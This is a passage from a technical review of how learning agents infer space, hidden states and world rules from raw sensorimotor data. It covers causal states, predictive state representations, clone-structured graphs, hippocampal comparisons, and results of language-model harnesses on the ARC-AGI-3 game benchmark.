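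If the surroundings then shift, this record is no longer correct. But for each old value of $p$, the agent can look for the new value that gives the same brightness, and so build a mapping $p' = \varphi(p)$ from old values to new ones.

Suppose, for example, that $p$ is the square of the sensor's position, and that all the lamps shift by 0.2:

| Old position | Old $p$ | New position with the same brightness | New $p$ |
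|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The agent sees only the two columns for $p$, in which the steps look uneven. But a shift of 0.2 always changes $p$ to $\varphi(p)$, whatever lamps are present and wherever they started. In this example, $\varphi(p) = (\sqrt{p} + 0.2)^2$. The agent can therefore recognise the same movement in completely different surroundings.

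The agent can also use the mapping to measure distance. Starting from 0.01 and applying it repeatedly gives 0.09, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81. Each step is the same movement, so these values must mark equally spaced positions, even though the gaps between the numbers differ.

In their simulation, Terekhov and O'Regan gave the agent two light sensors fixed side by side, because a single sensor often reads the same brightness in several places. The agent faced five lamps and went through 191 random shifts. If the same mapping connected the values in two pairs of $p$ values, the agent treated the distance within each pair as equal. The resulting scale closely matched the sensor's true position, although the original signal was highly distorted. The mappings had gaps where a large movement of the sensor hardly changed $p$.

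The researchers designed this procedure rather than leaving the agent to discover it. It also requires the surroundings to move as a rigid whole and then stay still during the next scan.

### An arm that maps its own reach

Laflaquière and colleagues extended these ideas to a simulated arm with three segments and four joints that moved in a plane. The arm had a simple eye at its tip, with six light sensors facing ten small lights. Only three numbers are needed to describe the eye's position and direction, so many different settings of the four joints give it the same position and direction. An agent can discover such settings because they always give the same readings as each other, whatever state the lights are in.

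In *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants*, Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2015) grouped joint settings in this way for 2,500 poses of the arm and measured the distances between the groups. The groups formed a three-dimensional, surface-like structure. Two of its dimensions behaved like a plane and the third like a circle, as expected for an eye that can move around a plane and turn through a full circle.

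These groups would also reflect changes that have nothing to do with space. For example, if the agent could adjust the sensitivity of its eye, each level of sensitivity would produce its own groups. *Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) therefore used Poincaré's test, which checks whether the agent can undo a change by moving. When the lights moved together as one object, the agent searched for an arm pose that restored the earlier readings. At other times the lights changed their arrangement, which no movement of the arm could undo.

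The object visited about 4,000 positions on a grid. The arm compensated for 648 of them, and nearly all the others were out of reach. The agent's map of the resulting poses had the correct neighbours next to each other but was curled into a tube. The map curled because it took its distances from the joint angles, and the same movement of the eye can require large or small changes in those angles depending on the arm's pose.

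To correct the distances on the map, the agent compensated for each movement of the object, starting from many different poses of its own. The object had moved by the same amount each time, so the agent gave all the compensating movements the same length. After ten rounds of adjustment, the map was a flat, regular grid that matched the eye's real positions apart from its scale and orientation. The shortest routes on the map now moved the eye in straight lines, rather than in curves as they had on the first map.

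However, to save computing time, the researchers calculated the compensating poses from the arm's geometry and the object's known movement instead of having the agent find them by trial and error. A real agent in this situation would have neither piece of information. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the signals contain the structure of space, but weak evidence that an agent could extract it unaided.

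Which changes an agent treats as spatial also depends on which ones it can cancel. The object in this experiment never rotated, so the agent didn't treat turning its eye as a movement in space. An agent can also treat a non-spatial change as spatial. If the two lamps in the earlier example could also brighten and dim together, the number of dimensions would become $2 + 3 - 3 = 2$, with brightness as the second. Laflaquière and colleagues accept this consequence, because the agent could compensate for a change in brightness just as it does for a movement. *Space as an invention of biological organisms* (2013) goes further, arguing that an agent could form spatial concepts even if physical space didn't exist, as long as it could cancel some changes.

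### Objects as parts that stay predictable

An agent that has learned the structure of space still has to identify the objects in it. Laflaquière and Hemion (2015), in *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience*, defined an object by the predictions it allows. After seeing a bottle's cap, an agent can predict that looking lower will show the label, wherever the bottle is standing. It can predict what is beside the bottle much less reliably. On this definition, an object is a set of sensor readings connected by movements that reliably lead from one to another in different scenes.

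The first test used a row of 150 cells, each with a value from 1 to 10. The object was a fixed pattern of 40 cells, and the agent's sensor read three neighbouring cells at a time. The agent found 27 distinctive readings in the first scene. The object then moved 350 times, and after each move the agent checked which of its predictions still held.

A clustering method sorted the readings into two groups. One contained seven readings from the object, and the movements between them always had the predicted result. The other was the background, which also looked like an object because it had never changed. Once the background had a 5% chance of changing between scenes, predictions about it became unreliable, while those about the object stayed the same. A second test, with three square objects on a two-dimensional grid, produced three reliable groups.

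An agent can separate an object from its surroundings only if it has seen one change without the other. The agent also had a lot of help in the tests. The researchers chose which readings were distinctive enough to store and how many groups to look for, and the agent already knew that the same motor command always moved its sensor by the same amount. It would not have recognised a rotated object.

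### Larger bodies and less help

Random exploration works for a robot with two motors, but it becomes impractical as the number of motors grows. With ten settings per motor, two motors have 100 combinations and twenty have $10^{20}$. Laflaquière and colleagues suggest that simple reflexes, such as following a moving object with the eyes, could guide exploration. They also point out that children's spatial reasoning takes six to ten years to mature, so a robot may also need a long time.

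Ordinary scenes are another difficulty. If one cup on a table moves, an agent can follow it with its eye, but the rest of the table will then shift in the image. The agent can't restore the whole image, so it would have to look for compensation in one part at a time.

Neural networks can replace some of the hand-built steps. In 2019, Laflaquière and Michael Garcia Ortiz trained a network to predict the next sensory reading from the current one and the motor commands. When the surroundings occasionally moved during training, the network's internal code for the motor commands came to reflect the real distances between positions of the sensor. The researchers did not build these distances into the network, but they chose how the agent explored.

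Recent work on physical robots has gone much further in learning how unknown bodies move, mostly by assuming more about the sensors. In *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks* (2025), Sizhe Lester Li and colleagues trained networks on video of robots carrying out random commands. Given a single camera image, such a network estimates how a small change in each command would move every visible point on the robot. The method worked on rigid and soft robotic hands without an engineer's model of how they moved. Like Pierce and Kuipers, the team assumed that small changes in motor signals have roughly proportional effects. But they also built in the fact that the input was a camera image of a three-dimensional scene, which a robot with uninterpreted sensors would have to discover.

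LocoFormer, which Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal introduced in 2025, instead gets its assumptions from training. They trained one controller on a very large number of randomly generated simulated robots. It could then control real legged and wheeled robots it had never encountered, and it used a long record of its recent experience to adjust to added weight and failed motors. It adapts far faster than an agent that starts from nothing because it has already learned what robot bodies are usually like. For a body unlike those it trained on, it might need slower exploration of the kind Pierce and Kuipers studied.

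## How can an agent tell apart situations that look the same?

A robot that has learned what its sensors and motors do can still mistake one place for another. On Pierce and Kuipers's map, for example, two identical corners would have appeared as a single place. The robot can't distinguish such places by its current sensor reading alone, but it often can by also using the readings before and after it.

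Suppose the agent in the ring of three cells has no map and receives only the stream dark, dark, light, repeated. It can count how often light comes next after different recent readings:

| Most recent readings | How often light comes next |
|---|---|
| dark | half the time |
| dark, dark | always |
| light, dark | never |
| light | never |

After a single dark reading, the next reading could be light or dark. Knowing the reading before it is enough to tell which, so "dark" must cover two different situations. Looking one step ahead doesn't reveal every difference, though. The next reading is dark after both "light" and "light, dark", but the one after that is dark in the first case and light in the second. The agent therefore has to compare whole sequences of future readings.

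### Causal states

The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young built a definition on this idea in 1989. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same causal state if they give every possible future the same probability:

$$P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h')$$

Once the agent has two readings from the ring, its history belongs to one of three causal states, one for each cell. A ring of six cells in which the pattern appears twice also has three causal states, because opposite cells have the same future. The definition therefore always gives the smaller ring.

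In 2004 Cosma Shalizi and Kristina Shalizi published a method for finding causal states in data. It needs a long stream of symbols and a limit on the length of the histories it considers. It begins with all histories in one state and lengthens them one reading at a time. If a statistical test shows that a longer history predicts the next reading differently from the other histories in its state, the method moves it to a state that matches, or to a new state if none matches.

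For the ring, this gives "dark, dark" its own state and leaves "light" and "light, dark" sharing one. The last stage checks that each state, combined with the next reading, leads to only one new state. Another dark reading turns "light" into "light, dark" but turns "light, dark" into "dark, dark", so the method gives them separate states. The output is a three-state machine with the same structure as the ring.

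If the limit on history length is too low, the method misses distinctions that depend on older readings. But each extra reading doubles the number of possible histories, so most long histories occur too rarely for a reliable test. A noisy sensor causes a deeper problem. If it misreads one time in ten, different histories give slightly different odds of being in each cell, and so slightly different odds for the next reading. By the strict definition, the three-cell ring then has infinitely many causal states.

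### How long an agent takes to synchronise

An agent with the right model still has to find out which state the environment is in. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Synchronizing to the Environment*, measured the difficulty by adding up the agent's uncertainty along the way:

$$S = \sum_{L=0}^{\infty} \mathcal{H}(L)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}(L)$ is the average uncertainty about the state after $L$ readings, in bits. Two equally likely states give one bit of uncertainty. In the ring, the agent starts with three equally likely cells, or 1.58 bits. A third of the time, the first reading is light and leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise one bit remains, so the average after one reading is 0.67 bits. After two readings the average is zero, and $S$ is about 2.25 bits.

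Crutchfield and Feldman also showed that an agent mistakes any structure it misses for randomness. If an agent in the ring only counts how often each reading occurs, it finds two dark readings for every light one and concludes that each reading contains 0.92 bits of randomness. If it takes the previous reading into account, the figure falls to 0.67 bits, and with two previous readings it falls to zero. An estimate that keeps falling as the agent uses a longer history is a sign that it hasn't found all the structure yet. Conversely, an agent that wrongly assumes it has synchronised will think the environment is more predictable than it is.

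### Predictions in place of hidden states

In 2001 Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed that an agent could describe its situation purely by the results it expects from experiments. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, derive this approach from a single matrix. Each row is a history. Each column is a test, which is a sequence of actions together with the readings they might produce. The entries are the probabilities that each test succeeds after each history. This is part of the matrix for the ring, where the only action is a step and the agent starts in an unknown cell:

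| History | dark | dark, dark | light | dark, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| dark | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| light | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dark, dark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| light, dark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column equals the first minus the second, so it adds nothing new. The full matrix is infinite, but every column is a weighted sum of the first three, which means that its rank is three. Singh and colleagues call such a set of columns core tests, and the agent's state is its list of predictions for them. When the agent takes action $a$ and receives reading $o$, it updates its prediction for each core test $q$:

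$$p(q \mid h, a, o) = \frac{p(a\,o\,q \mid h)}{p(a\,o \mid h)}$$

For example, after one dark reading the agent gives "light" a probability of 1/2. If the next reading is also dark, the new probability of light is the old probability of "dark, light" divided by the old probability of "dark", or 1/2 divided by 1/2. The agent is now certain that light comes next, without ever having referred to a cell.

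Singh and colleagues proved that an environment with $k$ hidden states has a matrix of rank at most $k$. The ring with the unreliable sensor therefore has a rank of three, despite its infinitely many causal states. However, Herbert Jaeger constructed a system of rank three that no finite number of hidden states can reproduce. Predictive states can describe it because their weights can be negative, as in the last column of the table, while the probabilities of moving between hidden states can't.

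In practice the agent has to estimate the matrix from experience. Random errors make almost every estimated column look independent of the others, so it is hard to tell which tests are needed. Because weights can be negative, a slightly wrong model can also predict probabilities below zero.

### Spectral learning

Spectral learning replaces the search for core tests with linear algebra. The agent first counts how often each short history comes before each short test. A singular value decomposition then splits this matrix into patterns, ordered by how much of it they account for. The agent keeps the $k$ strongest patterns, $U$, and treats the rest as noise. It then calculates one operator for each reading $x$, a matrix that updates the state when that reading arrives:

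$$B_x = U^\top P_{T,x,H}\,\big(U^\top P_{T,H}\big)^{+}$$

$P_{T,H}$ contains the frequencies of histories followed by tests, $P_{T,x,H}$ contains the frequencies of the same sequences with $x$ between the history and the test, and $+$ marks the pseudo-inverse, a form of division for matrices. In an environment with actions, each action-reading pair has its own operator.

If the histories and tests for the ring are single readings, the matrix has only two rows and two columns, so the method can't find three states. Pairs of readings are enough. After "dark, dark", the next two readings are always "light, dark"; after "dark, light", they are "dark, dark"; and after "light, dark", they are "dark, light". The matrix therefore has three equal nonzero entries and a rank of three. The operator for a dark reading turns the state that predicts "dark, dark" into the one that predicts "dark, light",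 and turns that state into the one that predicts "light, dark". The operator for a light reading then turns this third state back into the first.

In 2009 Daniel Hsu, Sham Kakade and Tong Zhang proved that a method of this kind learns hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions or rewards, from a moderate amount of data if the hidden states are different enough. Unlike methods that gradually improve a guess, it can't get stuck on a poor solution. But the pseudo-inverse divides by the smallest singular value that the agent keeps. If two states lead to nearly the same predictions, this value is tiny, so dividing by it turns small sampling errors into large ones.

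The agent also has to choose which histories and tests to count. *Selecting Bases in Spectral learning of Predictive State Representations via Model Entropy* (2016) studies this choice. For a combination lock, the only informative tests are as long as the remaining combination, and there are far too many tests of that length to count. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) applies the low-rank assumption to agents that also choose actions to earn rewards.

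### Several copies of each reading

Spectral learning produces operators that predict well but are hard to read as a map. George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021), in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, introduced a model that is much easier to read. It starts with several hidden states, called clones, for each possible reading. All the clones of "dark" produce a dark reading, but they can lead to different places. The learner has to work out from context which clone was active at each moment. If $C(x)$ is the set of clones of reading $x$, the probability of a record of readings and actions is

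$$\sum_{z_1 \in C(x_1)} \cdots \sum_{z_N \in C(x_N)} P(z_1) \prod_{n=1}^{N-1} P(z_{n+1}, a_n \mid z_n)$$

The learner uses expectation maximisation to search for transition probabilities that make its record as likely as possible. In each round, it uses the current transition probabilities to calculate how likely each clone was at each moment, given the readings before and after it. It then recalculates the transition probabilities, treating those estimates as counts.

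For the ring, suppose that "light" has one clone and "dark" has two, $D_1$ and $D_2$. At the start, light leads to $D_1$ with probability 0.6 and to $D_2$ with probability 0.4, and each dark clone leads to any of the three clones with equal probability. Each pair of dark readings then has four possible explanations. One of them, $D_1$ followed by $D_2$, gains probability in every round:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
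|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of $D_1$, then $D_2$ | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.996 |

The small initial preference for $D_1$ after light makes $D_2$ slightly more likely to come before light, and each round strengthens both tendencies. This produces a loop from light to $D_1$ to $D_2$ and back to light, which is the ring. If the two dark clones had started out exactly alike, the rounds would never have separated them.

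Fixing the reading of each clone also reduces computation. With four readings and 20 clones of each, there are 80 hidden states and 6,400 possible transitions between them. But once the readings before and after a step are known, only 20 clones are possible before the step and 20 after it, which leaves 400 transitions to consider.

Expectation maximisation can find a good solution rather than the best one, which is expected because finding the smallest automaton is hard. It also often uses more clones than it needs. The designer has to set the number of available clones in advance, and if there are too few, the model can't represent the environment.

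### What clone graphs recovered

George and colleagues tested the model on a simulated room with 48 cells but only four colours. The agent walked at random for 50,000 steps. Its actions were identified only by number, so it didn't know, for example, that one of them meant "north". The model recovered the layout of the room. After a final round of training that removed unused clones, it used exactly 48 states.

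A room that looks the same everywhere except near the walls is harder to learn, because a random walk can spend a long time in the uniform interior. The model learned a 6-by-8-cell room perfectly, but in a 9-by-11-cell room it couldn't distinguish a few cells in the middle. Without a record of the actions, it only partly recovered the layout.

In another experiment, the agent took separate walks of 10,000 steps in two rooms that shared a corner patch of nine cells. The model joined the rooms at that patch and could plan routes between parts of them that the agent had never visited on the same walk. The first room also contained an identical patch elsewhere, which the model kept separate because its surroundings were different.

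However, clones don't always correspond to places. When a simulated animal always ran a maze in a figure of eight, the model gave the shared corridor one set of clones for trips that ended in a left turn and another for trips that ended in a right turn, because what came after the corridor depended on the route. Such a map therefore reflects the agent's habits as well as the environment.

*Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs* (Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues, 2026) extended the model from symbols to images. Each cell of the simulated environments had a digit, and the agent saw a new handwritten example of it on each visit. The agent therefore had to discover that different images could show the same digit, and that the same digit could appear in different places. The team trained a clone graph together with a network that sorted the images into categories, so that errors in the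 map could also improve the sorting.

The four environments had between 16 and 87 places and up to ten digits. After 40,000 to 100,000 random steps in each, the system found every true connection between neighbouring places. Its raw transition probabilities also contained many weak false connections. In the largest environment, only 16% of the connections above a low threshold were true. The team removed nearly all the false ones by keeping only connections that the agent's most likely path used more than 20 times in 10,000 steps.

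Training the map and the image network together required extra terms to balance them. Without these terms, the map's objective dominated training, and the image network ended up putting every image into one category, which is very easy to predict. The number of clones was still fixed in advance, and nothing in these environments moved.

### Comparison with the hippocampus

George and colleagues proposed the clone graph as a theory of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. *Space is a latent sequence* (2022) develops the theory by treating space as something the brain infers from sequences. Some hippocampal cells in rats behave like the clones in the figure-of-eight maze, firing in a shared corridor only when the rat is about to turn in one particular direction.

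*Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* (Sun, Winnubst and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger test, because the researchers followed thousands of cells in each of 11 mice during learning. The mice ran along two virtual tracks, with water at a near location on one and a far location on the other. A visual cue early in the run showed which track it was. The tracks otherwise looked the same, and each had four similar grey stretches.

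At first, the activity in these look-alike places was similar. As the mice learned, it became nearly unrelated, first between the different grey stretches, then between the two tracks just before the far reward location, and finally just before the near one. In most mice, activity at the beginning and end of the two tracks remained similar. This fits the definition of a causal state, because once the mouse has its water, the type of track it has just run no longer helps predict what comes next.

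Sun and colleagues then trained several models on the same sequence of sights, and only the clone graph consistently separated the places in the same order as the mice did on average. Some recurrent networks ended with separate states but reached them in a different order. Transformers and LSTMs (recurrent networks with a long memory) predicted the next sight accurately without separating look-alike places in this way. A network can do this by keeping the information it needs in a small part of its activity while the rest stays similar. Transformers trained on other sequences, however, can encode belief states.

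The result supports the view that the hippocampus infers hidden states, but it doesn't show that the brain runs expectation maximisation. The order held on average, but individual mice varied. The clone graph received ready-made symbols for the sights and had 100 clones for each symbol.

### Reusing structure in a new place

A clone graph trained on one room learns only that room, but an animal in a new building already knows that taking one step north, east, south and then west brings it back to its starting point. *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller et al., 2020) describes a network that learns such regularities across many environments. It learns to predict the next reading from the readings and actions it receives.

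The network represents where the agent is separately from what is there. One part updates a code for the agent's position after every action, using weights that it learns slowly across all environments. A fast memory links each position code with the reading at that position, and starts over in each environment. Two cells that look the same have different position codes, so the network can store different surroundings for each. Small errors in the position code add up, and the network corrects them by retrieving earlier positions that had similar readings.

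Once the network knows the general structure, it needs to visit each place only once, without trying every connection. In one example, 18 steps are enough to infer 42 connections. The same design learns family relations, where "uncle" must lead to the same person as "father" followed by "brother".

After training, some of the network's units resembled grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, and others resembled place cells, which fire at particular locations. Whittington and colleagues predicted that when place cells change where they fire in a new environment, they keep some of their relationship to grid cells. Simultaneous recordings of both cell types supported this prediction.

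George and colleagues argue that their model has advantages over the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, because it can plan a route to any goal and calculates its beliefs exactly instead of approximating them. Clone graphs can also reuse structure to some extent. In one test, George and colleagues kept the transitions from a familiar room and relearned only which reading belonged to each state. After 20 steps along the edge of a new room with the same layout, the model found a shortcut through cells it had never visited. *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning* (2023) extends this to simulated three-dimensional rooms, where the agent looks for the stored layout that best explains what it sees. The comparison with mice doesn't settle which theory is better, because it mainly tested the clone graph against general-purpose networks.

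The mice also seemed to reuse what they had learned. Three of them needed an average of 483 trials to master the original cues but only 147 for each new pair. Their brain activity stayed much the same except at the cues.

### Unseen contexts and unseen properties

Sometimes the hidden part of the environment, such as the type of room a robot is in, stays the same for a while. The robot could keep a separate predictive model for each such context and infer that it is in the one whose model has the smallest prediction errors. But it first has to discover the contexts. *Discovering Latent States for Model Learning* (Hemion, 2016) suggests grouping readings that the robot can reach from one another by its own actions, because a change of context usually takes the robot to a different set of readings.

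Hemion tested this on a simulated robot like that of Laflaquière and colleagues, with a turning distance sensor and a movable wall. Grouping the readings worked when the wall only moved nearer or farther away. When the wall also rotated, the same reading could come from several wall positions, and the groups became unreliable. Hemion then grouped transitions from one reading to the next instead, which separated six positions correctly but meant the robot sometimes had to move before it could tell which context it was in.

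*Context Discovery for Model Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Hemion, 2016) repeated the grouping at ten levels, with each level covering a longer stretch of experience than the one below. A simulated robot that saw only the squares next to it wandered through rooms that each contained one of two sets of objects. After ten million steps and 46 distinct readings, the top level had two groups, one for each type of room. Hemion had chosen the number of groups at every level, including the two at the top. Prediction error motivated both studies, but the method only grouped transitions, and training a predictive model for each context was left for future work.

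An agent may also need to discover that things which look different have something in common. Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019), in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, gave a simple agent 27 objects, each identified only by a unique number. The objects differed in mass, charge and size, each with three possible values. The agent predicted the results of six experiments, two for each property, and strengthened the connections that led to correct predictions. No objects were aliased, but the agent could not tell an object's properties from its number.

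The agent had to go from an object to one of nine intermediate labels, and from that label to a prediction. After five million rounds, the labels stood for values such as "heavy". An analysis of the connections in 20 such agents found an average of 3.00 hidden variables. When the researchers withheld one combination of object and experiment during training, the agents predicted its result correctly 69% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. An agent without the intermediate labels learned the training tasks in about 10,000 rounds but could only guess the result of the withheld combination. The researchers set the number of labels to match the number of values, although early tests suggested that extra labels would slow learning only a little.

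### Data, scale and exploration

The ring takes only a few readings to learn, but larger environments take much more experience. The simulations below had different aims, so the numbers show only the rough scale:

| Study | What the agent had to discover | Experience | What the designers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| George and colleagues | 48 cells with four colours | 50,000 steps | clones for each colour |
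| Nikzad and colleagues | 16 to 87 places with handwritten digits | 40,000 to 100,000 steps | clones and number of image categories |
| Hemion | two types of room | 10 million steps | groups at each level |
| Ried and colleagues | three properties of 27 objects | 5 million rounds | number of labels |

Spectral learning has the best guarantees, but only if short tests reveal the differences between states. Methods that search for causal states don't need the number of states to be set in advance, but they work best with small sets of symbols and short memories. Clone graphs can use evidence from much further back because their states carry it forward. They have produced the clearest maps, in environments with up to about a hundred places, but they aren't guaranteed to find the right map.

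The clone graphs in the table and Hemion's groups all relied on random movement, whereas L* chooses its own experiments. Random movement is adequate in an open room but not in a combination lock, so *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations* (2023) studies how to choose actions that reveal a clone graph efficiently.

More recent agents also update their maps as they explore. The agent in *Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* builds its map while exploring layouts of 7 to 23 rooms. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) gives an agent a clone graph, which the agent adjusts after every reading using the last ten readings. That agent learned a map of 105 locations with only six colours.

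## How can an agent work out the rules of an unfamiliar world by experimenting?

A clone graph stores each connection between places separately, whereas a rule such as "a step into a wall has no effect" covers every wall, including walls the agent has never touched. An agent can look for such rules by proposing one, choosing an action to test it, and checking it against everything it has recorded. If any of those records contradict the rule, the agent revises it. It can then use the rule to plan.

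### Two rules and the action that separates them

Suppose a row of cells has a block in cell 2 and a lamp in cell 4. The agent presses a button, and the block moves to cell 3. The button may move the block to the right, or it may move the block towards the lamp and stop it there.

| Press | Block starts in | Prediction of "right" | Prediction of "towards the lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 2 | cell 3 | cell 3 |
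| 2 | cell 3 | cell 4 | cell 4 |
| 3 | cell 4 | cell 5 | cell 4 |

The agent can't tell which rule is right until the third press, because both rules predict the same results for the first two. If it can carry the lamp, it can find out one press sooner by putting the lamp in cell 1 after the first press. The second press would then move the block to cell 4 under one rule and back to cell 2 under the other.

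When an agent is considering more than two possible rules, the most informative test is usually the one that comes closest to splitting them into two groups the agent considers equally likely. The agent may still choose a less informative test if the most informative one risks losing a life in a game or damaging a robot.

Suppose the third press leaves the block in cell 4. "The button does nothing" explains that press but not the first two, so the agent has to check each new rule against the whole record. "The block moves towards the lamp" and "the block moves right, except from cell 4" both fit all three presses. An agent with Solomonoff's preference for short programs would favour whichever rule is shorter, but moving the lamp would test them directly.

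### Rules written as programs

A rule can be tested this way only if it makes definite predictions, as a computer program does. *Making sense of sensory input* (2021), by Richard Evans and colleagues, describes the Apperception Engine, an influential early system they built to find such rules. It takes a sequence of readings and searches for a theory that explains them. A theory lists some objects, their starting properties, and if-then rules for how those properties change. For the ring of three cells, it could list the cells, mark one as light, and have a single rule that moves the agent to the next cell.

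The engine's theories can include objects and properties that no sensor detects. They must also meet conditions of unity inspired by the philosopher Immanuel Kant. For example, relations must connect all the objects, either directly or through other objects. The engine searches for the simplest theory that meets these conditions. It can then use that theory to predict later readings, reconstruct earlier ones and fill gaps. The team tested it on simple tunes, cellular automata, letter sequences from intelligence tests and scenes in which objects hid one another.

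The engine only observed, so it could not experiment by pressing the button a third time. Its search also slowed as theories grew larger, which is unsurprising because even finding the smallest automaton that fits a record of observations is hard.

Language models can generate candidate rules faster, because they have been trained on a great deal of code and many descriptions of games. In 2024 Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced WorldCoder, in which a language model writes an environment's rules as Python code and repairs the code when its predictions don't match what the agent observes. WorldCoder also favours programs under which the agent could reach its goal, which gives the agent a reason to test them. A person can read these rules, unlike the world models that neural networks learn from pixels. But WorldCoder typically starts with a ready-made description of the objects,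 which an agent in a new world would have to construct.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI competitions, released a test of this whole process in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, each a series of levels on a 64 by 64 grid whose cells can each be one of 16 colours. The player has up to seven actions, including undoing a move and clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. The games are turn-based, so the player can think for as long as it likes between moves.

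The designers tested each game on members of the public, usually ten per game, and kept it only if at least two people completed every level on their first attempt. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. The designers also required that random play beat no level after the easy first one in automated runs of a million steps.

The score measures how many actions a player needs, including those it spends on exploring. Let $h$ be the human baseline for a level, which is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and let $a$ be the AI's number. The AI's score for the level is

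$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a maximum of 115%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels have more weight: the second counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. In a game with six levels, an AI that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores $(1+2+3)/21$, or 29%. If it needed twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 7%. No game can score above 100%.

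The foundation published 25 of the games and kept the other 110 private. It doesn't count scores on the public games as progress, because those games are easier and developers can prepare for them. To illustrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models on private games, at 0.50%. The other three scored between 0.1% and 0.4%.

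### Correct observations, wrong theories

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays by two newer models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It calls the most common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", meaning that the models noticed what an action did but didn't work out how it fitted into the game.

In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had seen one action turn the bucket and another pour paint. It never worked out how to combine the two actions to copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

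In another game, Opus 4.7 beat the first level in 37 actions by acting on the false hypothesis that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets. Like the first two presses of the button, the first level's result fit both the true rule and a false one, and winning made the false rule look better supported.

The models' knowledge of other games also misled them. GPT-5.5 treated one game as the brick-breaking game Breakout when the task was to transform a key. In a game about mirror images, it mentioned the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong instead of testing that idea. Opus 4.7 tended to commit to one theory too early, while GPT-5.5 often failed to commit to any.

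### How Schema builds and tests a program

A harness, the software that manages an AI model's memory, tools and calls, can make the model test its theories more carefully. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), by Sergey Rodionov, describes a harness that had GPT-5.5 write each game as a Python program, check the program against past moves and plan with it. It solved 15 of the 25 public games, with a mean score of 58%.

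*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness from Impossible Research, UC Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon that divides the problem into two steps. State grounding turns the 4,096 coloured cells into objects with properties, such as an orange key in a certain place. Mechanism discovery finds the rules by which actions change those properties. The two steps depend on each other, because a rule about keys is useless if the program has classified the key as part of the wall.

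The full account, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, writes the program $P$ as a function. In this report's notation,

$$(\hat{x}', z') = P(z, x, a)$$

Here $x$ is the current observation, $a$ is the action and $\hat{x}'$ is the predicted next observation. The variable $z$ carries forward any information the program needs from earlier observations.

The language model writes the program $P$, and the harness supplies tools for testing and using it. One tool replays every recorded move through the program and lists the wrong predictions. In one game, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The replay showed that 138 of 139 moves matched. After the model added a rule for the colour change, all 139 moves matched.

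Another tool searches for a plan within the program, so the search uses no moves in the game. The plan can aim for a win or for a situation that would test an uncertain rule. The harness then carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction is wrong.

A text game from another test, DiG-bench, shows the model choosing experiments. A hidden rule accepts some strings of the letters a, b, c and d. The player can try strings freely, but then has to classify new ones and loses a life for each mistake. With Schema, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried 12 strings on one level:

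| Rule at the time | Strings tried next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | a | accepted |
| ends in a | b, c, d, ab, ba | all rejected, so "ba" refutes the rule |
| starts and ends in a | aa, aba, ac | all accepted, so "ac" refutes the rule |
| more a's than b's | baa, abba, cad | accepted, rejected, accepted, as predicted |

The model then classified all eight test strings correctly. But the 12 strings also fit the rule "contains an a, and fewer than half of its letters are b", which would have misclassified the test string "dbdacb". The model classified that string correctly because it favored the simpler rule.

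### Which parts of the loop mattered

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in the company's own coding harness and 99.2% with Schema. With Schema, it finished all 183 levels in 9,835 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline.

To find out which parts helped, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten games that took people the most actions:

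| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| complete | 72.9% |
| without checks against the record | 62.3% |
| without the search for plans | 59.2% |
| with notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| without stopping after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

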